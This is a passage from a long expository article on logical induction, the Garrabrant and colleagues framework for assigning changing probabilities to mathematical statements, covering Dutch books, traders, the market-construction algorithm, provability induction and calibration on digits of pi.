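# Logical inductors and why no constant probability distribution over logical statements can be one

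## Probabilities for mathematical statements and the betting test they must pass

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk. For a theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic, probabilities that never change cannot pass this betting test. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, introduced the idea. It belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which asks how a reasoner should hold partial beliefs about questions that known rules already settle but that nobody has had time to work out.

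The standard example is a late digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that anyone asked for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten. Yet the digit is fixed, and a long enough computation would determine it using rules mathematicians have known for centuries. No computer will finish that computation soon. The record in late 2025 was 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. Mathematicians have many other beliefs of this sort. For example, before anyone has checked a very large number N for divisors, a reasonable guess at the chance that it is prime is about 1/ln N.

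Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this doubt from the familiar kind by imagining a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they did not see. They have to look at the coin, because thinking will not help. They may also know the input but be unsure of the output because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they have not done the calculation. In that case, thinking alone can and should change their mind.

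### What ordinary probability theory requires

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, computing it proves φ. Every statement then implies φ, including "1+1=2", so φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same computation proves "not φ", so "not φ" has probability 1 and φ has probability 0. The law therefore rules out 1/10 and every other probability except the correct 0 or 1, so a reasoner must already know whether the digit is a 7 to obey it.

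The usual defence of these laws is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti developed in 1937. It treats a degree of belief as a price. Someone who believes H to degree 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees one side a loss. Suppose that H₁ and H₂ cannot both be true, and that a person prices them at 30 and 40 cents but prices "H₁ or H₂" at 60. A bookie sells this person the two separate tickets for 70 cents and buys the joint ticket for 60. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book against prices that break any of the axioms. It also gives the converse theorem of Lehman and Kemeny (1955), that no finite set of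 bets guarantees a loss against prices that obey the axioms. The argument has well-known weaknesses. A person can refuse to bet, and, as Alan Hájek has stressed, prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if the bets run the other way. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that such prices make each of several bets look fair when the bets cannot all be fair together.

Requiring a reasoner to be safe from Dutch books is too strict for mathematics. If the reasoner sells a ticket that pays $1 if a provable statement is true, a bookie who buys it for less than $1 is certain to profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) takes up Ellery Eells's point that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Safety from Dutch books therefore requires *logical omniscience*, which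 means certainty about everything that logic can prove. Nobody has it, and it is hard to see why lacking it should be irrational. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives the example of a first-year student about to draw up the truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is a tautology. A student who starts out unsure of the formula and grows surer as each of the four rows comes out true is reasoning well, yet by this standard every stage before the last is a mistake.

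In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good considers the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7, which nobody had then checked. He remarks that a probability of about 1/10 is the natural one, at least for betting, but that his own theory rules it out. He therefore revises an axiom that gave equivalent statements the same probability, so that it applies only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. Beliefs that conflict with a new proof then become unreasonable only when the proof arrives.

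Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, also objects that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed that a set of bets should count as a sure loser for a given person at a given time only if it loses in every world that the person has not yet ruled out, even though some of those worlds may be logically impossible.

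Pettigrew works this through for someone with beliefs about three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B" but the person has not noticed. The person treats all eight combinations of true and false as possible, so no set of prices between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss. Once the person notices that C is "A or B", only four combinations remain possible. The price of C must then be at least as high as the price of either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If the person also learns that A and B can't both be true, a fifth combination is ruled out, and the price of C must equal that sum.

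These repairs permit doubt but give little guidance on how much is right. Before anyone computes the digit, Good's amended axiom permits a probability of 9/10 as well as 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues object that earlier relaxations leave open what to believe about a connection that a reasoner suspects but has not proved. Their own proposal keeps the shrinking set of worlds, but it lets the betting go on forever and limits the bookie's computing time.

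### Sentences, theories and worlds

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, that is true or false once every symbol has an interpretation. "1+1=2" and "1+1=3" are both sentences, but "x > 3" is not one until x is specified. Arithmetic can also encode claims about computer programs, so "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" is a sentence of arithmetic, one that is quick to write out but slow to check.

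A *theory* is a consistent set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. PA proves some sentences and refutes others by proving their negations. Sentences that it neither proves nor refutes are *undecidable* in PA. Kurt Gödel showed that one of these is the sentence that expresses, in coded form, that PA is consistent. PA always proves or refutes a claim about a single digit of π, however late the digit comes, because computing the digit amounts to a proof.

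A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of proved sentences, adding to it daily and never removing any. The list on day n is called Dₙ. In the standard example from Garrabrant and colleagues, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A deductive process can also be pictured as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. "1+1=2" enters the database early, and the correct value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π enters extremely late.

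A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Such a world can be mathematically impossible. Until the process publishes "1+1=2", or something else that settles it, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1 is not 2. There may even be plausible worlds in which "every number has property P" is true while "7 has property P" is false, because the step from a general claim to its instances relies on axioms of logic that the process also has to publish. But because every plausible world respects "not", exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true in each from the first day. As Dₙ grows, it rules out worlds, much as in the example with A, B and C. If a sentence is undecidable, there will always be plausible worlds in which it is true and others in which it is false.

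A *coherent distribution* assigns probability 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences, and if the theory proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, it gives "φ or ψ" the sum of their probabilities. An undecidable φ may have probability 0.3, provided "not φ" has 0.7. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that such an assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the whole theory. The digits of π are the same in all of those worlds, so every claim about a digit gets 0 or 1. A coherent distribution therefore describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything the theory proves, and Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a condition to describe doubt about digits.

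### Prices, markets and traders

The *price* of a sentence on a given day is the probability a reasoner gives it, treated as the cost in dollars of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Pₙ(φ) denotes the price of φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy shares of φ from the reasoner that day for 75 cents each, or sell them to the reasoner at the same price. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. This means that some program can take any day and any sentence and return the price, which is a rational number from 0 to 1. The prices don't have to change, so one computable list repeated every day is also a market.

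A *trader* is a rule that each day turns the price history, including that day's prices, into orders to buy and sell shares. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the day's prices are 90 cents for "1+1=2", 5 cents for "1+1≠2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" and sells three of "1+1≠2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. A trader may sell shares it does not own, but it then owes $1 per share if the sentence is true. At the day's prices, every order has a net value of zero, because the cash and the shares cancel. A trader can gain only where the prices differ from the truth values in the worlds that remain.

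A trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in a price changes the number of shares only slightly. Without this rule, a trader could exploit self-reference. Arithmetic can express a sentence χ that is true exactly when the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents, so a share of χ is worth $1 if that price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader whose orders could jump would buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, and it would profit at any price the reasoner posted. A continuous trader that buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 must place an order of zero at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price and lose nothing to the trader.

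In practice, the rule requires traders to set the size of each order with a formula. The formula may combine past and present prices and rational numbers using only addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that is never below 1. For example, a trader may buy a number of shares equal to the price of φ on day 6 minus the price of ψ on day 7, or none if the difference is negative. If those prices are 0.5 and 0.2, the trader buys 0.3 of a share. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, meaning that the trader knows the prices only to finitely many decimal places.

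A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its trading rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without such a limit, a trader could exploit any market. Because a market is computable, a trader with unlimited time could run the market's own program, learn the coming price of χ, and place a flat order to buy or sell one share. A flat order ignores the posted price, so it is trivially continuous. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on χ, and by waiting for each bet to settle before placing another on a fresh sentence of the same form, it could keep collecting forever while risking about a dollar. An efficient trader cannot do this to a market whose program takes too long for it to simulate. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would also be possible and would give less capable reasoners that run faster, but Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomials because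 they are convenient to combine.

### Exploitation

A trader's *plausible net worth* on day n is the value of its cash and shares in a world still plausible on that day. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in that world and nothing otherwise. Because there are many plausible worlds, a trader usually has many plausible net worths on the same day. A trader that has bought one share of φ for 20 cents is up 80 cents in the worlds where φ is true and down 20 cents in the others. If φ is undecidable, both net worths remain plausible forever.

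Now collect these figures over all days and all worlds:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is a world plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the shares the trader bought and sold on day i and the cash it paid or received, and W(…) is their total value in world W. The trader *exploits* the market, relative to the deductive process, if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. Bounded below means that the trader's net loss never exceeds some fixed sum, on any day, in any world plausible on that day. Not bounded above means that for every sum, there is some day and some world plausible on that day in which the trader's net gain is larger.

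A trader can exploit the market without ever being paid, because gains in a world that is still plausible are enough. Suppose the market prices an undecidable sentence φ at 50 cents on the first day and halves the price every day after that, while a trader buys one share a day. The trader spends less than $1 in total, so it is never down by as much as $1 in any world. Each share is worth $1 in the worlds where φ is true, and some of these worlds always remain plausible because the theory never refutes φ. After a thousand days, the trader is more than $999 up in them. No share ever pays out, since the process never publishes φ, and the trader loses its money in the worlds where φ is false, but it still exploits the market. If the price had stayed at 20 cents, the trader would have failed, because its losses in the worlds where φ is false would have grown by 20 cents a day without limit.

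The trader's gains can come from different worlds on different days. A world in which the trader was rich on day 50 may be ruled out by day 60, but its value for day 50 stays in the set. Losses are treated the same way, so if a trader is deep in debt on some day in a world where 1+1=3, that debt counts if the world is still plausible on that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader that buys one share of it each day. Suppose the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10 and has published nothing earlier that settles it. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are worthless in the worlds where 1+1 is not 2, so its worst plausible net worth is −$4.50. On day 10 those worlds are ruled out. In every remaining world, the trader's ten shares are worth $10 and cost $5, so it is $5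 ahead. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its plausible net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit. A later publication date would make the early losses larger but still finite, and the trader does not need to know the date in advance.

The shares in that example do eventually pay. In their other example none ever will. Let φ and ψ be undecidable sentences such that PA proves "φ or ψ". (Any undecidable φ will do, with "not φ" as ψ.) The market sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each, for $2 and $3. Its net worth depends on the world:

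| World | Ten shares of φ | Ten shares of ψ | Net worth after paying $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $10 | $10 | +$15 |
| only φ true | $10 | $0 | +$5 |
| only ψ true | $0 | $10 | +$5 |
| neither true | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

Once the process has published "φ or ψ", no world of the last kind is plausible, and the trader is at least $5 up in all the others. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, the profit grows by at least $5 a day, and the possible losses stop growing on the day the disjunction is published. This is the same Dutch book as the one against bad addition. A coherent distribution would give φ and ψ probabilities that total at least 1, but here the prices total 50 cents, so the trader can profit without any view on which of the two sentences is true.

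A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

The criterion is weaker than the old ban on Dutch books, because the bookie must compute its bets quickly and the market is allowed to lose a finite amount. A market may price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days and lose half a million dollars to a trader that buys one share a day. If the market then raises the price to $1 and keeps it there, the trader gains nothing more and has not exploited it. The criterion is still demanding, because there are infinitely many efficient traders, each can target a different kind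 of error in the prices of infinitely many sentences, and the market fails if any one of them exploits it. It is not obvious that any market can meet this criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues had to construct one to show that it is possible.

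## An algorithm whose changing beliefs pass the test

For every deductive process, some market meets the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing a program that computes such a market. Traders submit rules rather than finished orders, so the program can work out what trades a rule would make at any prices before it posts the real ones. They first show how to use this advantage against a single trader, then combine all the efficient traders into one.

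### Prices that one trader cannot beat

Suppose a trader's rule for the day is to buy T(p) shares of one sentence φ at price p, where a negative T(p) means selling. The program looks for a price at which this trade makes no profit, whether φ is true or false. Any price at which T(p) is zero works. A price of $1 also works if the trader still buys, because a share never pays more than $1, and a price of $0 works if the trader still sells.

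To show that such a price always exists, Garrabrant and colleagues define a way of adjusting prices:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + T(p)))

The adjustment adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Adding shares to a price is odd, but it is useful because the price stays unchanged only if the trader orders nothing there, buys at $1, or sells at $0. At least one such price exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves some point where it is. For one sentence, the cube is the interval from 0 to 1. If the trader deals in k sentences, the cube needs k dimensions, because the trader's order for one sentence may depend on the price of another, so the program has to find all k prices together.

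Traders must respond continuously to prices because the theorem does not cover discontinuous maps. The jumping trader of the previous section buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. For this trader, the adjustment sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero, so every price changes. Whatever price the program posts, the trader gains at least 50 cents in some world.

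An unchanged price may be an irrational number, but a market must post rational prices. For example, a trader that orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p orders nothing only when p = 1/√2, or about 70.7 cents. The program therefore accepts an approximation, as long as the trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. At 70 cents, this trader buys 0.02 of a share and can gain 0.6 of a cent. That is within the limit through day 7, but on day 8 the limit falls to about 0.4 of a cent, so the program must find a closer price, such as 70.7 cents, at which the trader can gain less than a hundredth of a cent.

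The program finds these prices by testing combinations of rational prices for the sentences in the rule, one at a time, until one passes. Each test is finite, because k sentences allow at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, and the program can calculate the trader's gain in each. The search always ends, because the gains vary continuously with the prices and some rational prices are as close as necessary to the unchanged prices. The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, so the trader's total gain never exceeds $1 in any world and the trader cannot exploit the market.

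### Budgets

The program limits each trader's losses before it combines the traders into one by adding their orders together. Without these limits, one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. If one trader wins $1 a day and the other loses $1 a day, the combined trader wins nothing, so prices that limit its winnings do nothing to stop the first trader from winning.

The program limits the trader's losses by giving it a budget of b dollars. The trader's remaining budget in a plausible world is b plus its net worth there from earlier days. If the day's order could lose more than that in some plausible world, the program shrinks the whole order until the possible loss is within the remaining budget. For example, a trader that started with $5 and has lost $3 in some plausible world has $2 left there. If its next order would lose $4 in that world, the program halves the order. If the trader's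 original orders, without any shrinking, would have brought its net worth to −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time, the program cancels all its later orders.

How much an order can lose depends on the day's prices, so how much the program shrinks it also depends on them. The dependence is continuous, and the formula uses only operations that traders are allowed, so the fixed-point argument still applies to a trader on a budget. A large enough budget does not restrict a trader that exploits the market, because such a trader's plausible net worth has a lower bound. If the budget exceeds the greatest possible loss, the program never shrinks the trader's orders.

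Only the budgeting step uses the deductive process. The search for prices limits traders' gains in every world, including worlds where 1+1 is 3. Theorems from the deductive process affect prices only by narrowing the set of worlds in which a trader's losses count against its budget.

### All efficient traders in one

The construction lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial, such as n³ + 5. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid trading rule by then, the trader makes no trades that day. Every pair therefore gives an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time. The construction needs these time limits because no general method can tell whether a program will always finish in polynomial time.

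Nobody can say in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the construction includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and adds them up. Garrabrant and colleagues call the resulting trader a trading firm. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders take part on any day. Each has infinitely many possible budgets, but beyond a certain size, a larger budget doesn't change the day's orders, so the program can add up the weights of all the larger budgets in one step.

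The shrinking weights limit the firm's losses. Trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^−(k+b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. Suppose trader 10 exploits the market and its losses always stay below $5. The firm gives the version of this trader with a $5 budget a weight of 1/32,768. When the trader is $1 million ahead, the firm has gained about $30 from it and lost at most $2 on everything else. Because the trader's gains have no upper limit, the firm's gains have none either, so the firm also exploits the market.

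But the program sets each day's prices to counter the firm's trading rule for that day, so the firm can never be more than $1 ahead. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the market, so the market is a logical inductor.

Individual traders can still do well against it. For trader 10, the argument rules out only a gain of more than 3 × 32,768 = $98,304, because a larger gain would put the firm more than $1 ahead even if it lost $2 elsewhere. This limit doubles with each later trader on the list.

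### A toy market with two traders

A small example shows how these prices move. Suppose that the firm has only two traders, A and B, which trade in one sentence φ and have a budget of $1 each. A orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. B orders 0.3 − p shares. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the firm orders

¼(0.9 − p) + ⅛(0.3 − p) = 0.2625 − 0.375p

shares. This is zero at p = 0.70. (The example uses exact solutions and ignores the small gains that the real search tolerates.) At 70 cents, A buys 0.2 of a share and B sells 0.4, and after weighting, each order comes to 0.05 of a share. The market neither gains nor loses, whatever the truth about φ. If φ is true, A profits at B's expense, and if φ is false, B profits at A's. In slides for a talk in August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the method in these terms: the right prices make the traders trade mostly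 with each other.

Now suppose that the deductive process publishes φ on day 2.

| Day | Price of φ | A buys | B sells | B's total loss if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 cents | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12 cents |
| 2 to 8 | 70 cents | 0.2 | 0.4 | rises to 96 cents |
| 9 | 80 cents | 0.1 | 0.2 | $1 |
| 10 | 90 cents | 0 | 0 | $1 |

When the proof of φ appears on day 2, the price stays at 70 cents because B keeps selling at that price, losing 12 cents a day. By day 9 B has only 4 cents left, so the program shrinks B's order and the price rises to 80 cents. On day 10, B has no money left and A alone determines the price. Without the proof, A would have run out of money first, because the worlds where φ is false would still count after day 2, and A stands to lose 14 cents a day in them.

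The price of a published theorem should go to $1, but A holds it at 90 cents. Suppose a third trader joins on day 10 with a weight of 1/16 and orders 1 − p shares. The price rises to 92 cents. At that price, A sells 0.02 of a share and loses about a sixth of a cent each day. A has $1.50 to lose, its budget plus 50 cents in winnings, so it can hold the price below $1 for more than 900 days. The full construction also includes copies of A and B with larger budgets, which last even longer.

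### Learning faster than proofs arrive

Getting theorems right eventually is easy. A program could price every sentence at zero and raise a sentence to $1 when the deductive process publishes it. A logical inductor must do better than this, as a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction* shows. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems, and suppose that some program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then

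Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the theory refutes all the sentences instead, the prices go to 0. The theorem concerns a new sentence each day, and that sentence's proof may be far too long for the deductive process to have reached it by that day.

To see why this holds, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader waits for such a day, buys one share, and holds it until the deductive process has settled the sentence. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 10 cents ahead. It then waits for the next low price and does the same again. It never has more than 90 cents at stake, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. The same argument works for any fixed price below $1. The trader only has to write down the sentences, which is quick, and check from time to time whether the deductive process has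 proved the one it bought. Even if the first proof takes a day, the second 10 days, the third 100, and so on, the trader completes infinitely many rounds.

The full proof corrects two details. The trader must respond continuously to prices, so it buys a fraction of a share when the price is only slightly low. Checking whether the published sentences settle φₙ can also take too long for an efficient trader, so the trader spreads the check over many days and treats the bet as open until the check finishes.

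In the paper's main example, a slow program called prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory cannot prove this in general. It can prove each single case, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", by running prg on input n. Each sentence is quick to write down, because it only has to describe the program. Provability induction therefore applies, and the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. If the deductive process needs 2ⁿ days to run prg on input n, then on day 100 the market must price a sentence whose proof will not appear for about 10³⁰ days. From some day on, it prices all such sentences above 99 cents as they come up. A program that waits for proofs would price them at zero, and the trader would make a dollar a round. Provability induction does not determine how to divide the probability among the three outputs, which the calibration theorems address.

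A logical inductor can come to believe a sentence arbitrarily long before the deductive process proves it. The slides give an example based on Gödel's self-referential sentences. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and any n, arithmetic can express a sentence G(n) that is true exactly when G(n) has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer. If the theory is consistent, it proves every G(n), but only with proofs longer than f(n) characters. Writing down G(n) takes about log n steps, so its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

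Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before verifying it. MIRI, the institute behind the paper, gives the example of a fast method for writing programs that all eventually stop. A logical inductor learns to predict that each program will stop, and it does so about as fast as the method can write them.

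Pairing the nth sentence with day n is only a convention, and the theorem also holds at faster rates than one sentence a day. The sentences in even positions form an efficient sequence, as do those in odd positions, so the theorem applies to each half and covers two sentences a day. By the same reasoning, the price on day n of the sentence in position n² is close to $1 when n is large. A separate theorem, on persistence, shows that the price of φₙ stays near $1 on every day after day n, with an error that shrinks as n grows.

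In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give the general idea behind such results. If a fast method can find a pattern in what is provable and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use that method to make money. The guarantee covers only fast methods, so provability induction does not apply to a family of sentences whose theorems take longer than polynomial time to pick out.

### What the algorithm lacks

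The construction is far too slow to use. Every day it runs more traders for longer and then searches for prices by trial and error. For just 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations of prices, and each may need checking against about a million combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and note that it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers, which their definition leaves unspecified. MIRI describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical and compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. That theory weighs all computable hypotheses by simplicity. No program can carry it out exactly, but it has inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a version with a few simple traders and approximate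 prices would work well in a narrow domain.

Any logical inductor for arithmetic must take longer than polynomial time to compute its prices. Otherwise, an efficient trader could run the market's own program and exploit the market. The algorithm also cannot focus on a particular question, so someone who wants its price for Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it prices everything else.

The theorems also give no deadlines. By provability induction, the price of φₙ on day n eventually stays above 99 cents, but this could take a week or 10¹⁰⁰ days. A faster algorithm would not solve this problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor for arithmetic has a computable deadline. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε and compute a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, provided φ is a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether φ is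 a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day past the deadline on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds. This method would decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic has a proof, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that.

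## Digits of pi: what calibration in the limit means

Provability induction covers sequences of sentences that are all provable or all refutable. A mixed sequence is harder, because no single probability suits all its members. In the standard example, from Garrabrant and colleagues, φₙ is the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which takes three lines to define but grows faster than any exponential tower of fixed height. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61. The decimals there are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three sentences are false. The fourth position is roughly 2^(2^(2^65,536)), a number too large to write out in full.

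φₙ is still quick to write, because it contains the definition of Ack rather than its value. PA eventually proves or refutes every φₙ, and the price of φₙ then approaches $1 or $0. Until then, 10 cents seems sensible if there is no shortcut to computing the digit. But the digit either is a 7 or isn't, so we have to define carefully what it would mean for 10 cents to be correct.

### Scoring the price on day n

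Probabilistic forecasts are usually judged by their calibration, which *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when they gave a chance of rain of about 30%, and the same holds for every other probability they give. This standard doesn't require any single forecast to be right or wrong.

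A sentence in a market has a price every day, so a test of calibration must specify which day's price counts. Garrabrant and colleagues score the price of the nth sentence on day n. For the digits of π, the proof arrives extremely long after day n, so this price is a real forecast. The final price would not test forecasting, because any market that copies the published proofs eventually gets every decidable sentence right. Taking all the prices from one fixed day would not work either, because on any given day the market they construct has prices above zero for only finitely many sentences.

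Their first result, *recurring calibration*, applies to any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient program can write down. Choose a band of prices, say from 79 to 81 cents, and give each sentence a weight wᵢ according to its price on day i. The weight is 0 outside the band and 1 well inside it, with a steady slope near the edges. If the slope is half a cent wide, a price of 80 cents counts in full and a price of 79.25 cents counts half. Let tᵢ be 1 if the theory proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes it. The frequency of truth inside the band, up to day n, is then

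(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Suppose the market keeps returning to the band, so that the weights add up to infinity. If the frequency converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If it doesn't converge, it still has a *limit point* in that range, meaning a value that it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

A reasoner can easily achieve good calibration without predicting well. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if too few of a reasoner's 80% predictions come true, it can raise the proportion by also giving 80% to a few statements it is sure of. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day.

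The second result, *recurring unbiasedness*, catches the forecaster who always says 50%. It allows any weights between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity, as long as an efficient program can write the formula for each day's weight. The formula may use the prices up to that day, under the same continuity rule that applies to traders. The bias up to day n is the weighted average gap between price and truth:

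[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

For a logical inductor, zero is always a limit point of this bias, so if the bias converges, it converges to zero. When the weights select only prices within a given band, this result becomes the calibration theorem. With weights of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, the lazy forecaster's bias stays at −50%, because the forecast on odd days is 50% and it always rains. A logical inductor cannot have such a lasting bias on mathematical sentences if an efficient method can identify the sentences on which it errs.

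### Clusters, and why the bias may never settle

Both theorems promise only a limit point when frequencies fail to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth cluster make the same claim, that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even. The digits at the first three positions are odd, even and odd, which gives the first rows of this table:

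| Clusters so far | Sentences so far | True so far | Frequency of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| 4, if the next digit is even | 1,111 | 1,010 | 91% |
| 4, if the next digit is odd | 1,111 | 10 | 1% |

Each cluster is more than nine times the size of all the earlier ones together, so the frequency is above 90% or below 10% at the end of every cluster. If even and odd digits both keep appearing, the frequency swings between these extremes forever.

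A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price every one of these sentences at 50 cents. Its record will look very poor at the end of every cluster and good only briefly in between, such as after 20 sentences, when exactly 10 have been true. A trader could do little to exploit this. If it bought a share a day through the ninth cluster, it would hold 100 million shares that all depend on one digit, and would be down $50 million in the worlds where that digit is odd. The digit stays unsettled long after the cluster ends, and the next cluster is ten times larger, so a trader with a fixed limit on its losses cannot bet this way.

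Garrabrant and colleagues decided against scoring each sentence given the answers to the earlier ones. This method would account for clusters in which the first answer determines the rest. But the first n − 1 sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of answers, and small errors spread over that many cases would make the price of the nth sentence useless.

Leaving time between the sentences that count does help. In the third result, *unbiasedness from feedback*, the weights may be above zero only on a sparse list of days, and a program must be able to work out the answer for each listed day in time proportional to the number of the next. Suppose that settling the mth sentence takes 2ᵐ steps. The days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ then begin a suitable list. On such a list the bias converges to zero, rather than merely having zero as a limit point. But the guarantee covers very few days. In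 the example, only four come before day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Garrabrant and colleagues think this may be the best anyone can hope for, since on sequences like the clusters the prices may be pure guesswork.

### Why the price of a 7 approaches 10 cents

The theorems so far concern averages. For the digits themselves, Garrabrant and colleagues prove something stronger about each day's price. They call a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p, relative to a market, if the weighted frequency of truth converges to p for every choice of weights that recurring unbiasedness allows. In other words, no efficient method can pick out a batch of the sentences that is true more often, or less often, than the rest, even with the market's own prices to help. Their theorem is that for any efficiently written pseudorandom sequence,

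Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞.

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense. If they are, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. The digits are completely determined, so "random" describes only how they look to anyone working within the time limit.

The trader used to prove the theorem resembles the one for provability induction, but it profits on average rather than on every share. Suppose that the price of φₙ on day n falls below 8 cents on infinitely many days. The trader orders nothing at 9 cents or above, a full share at 8 cents or below, and a fraction in between. Its unsettled shares may never total more than one, so each day it scales its order down to fit what is left of that limit.

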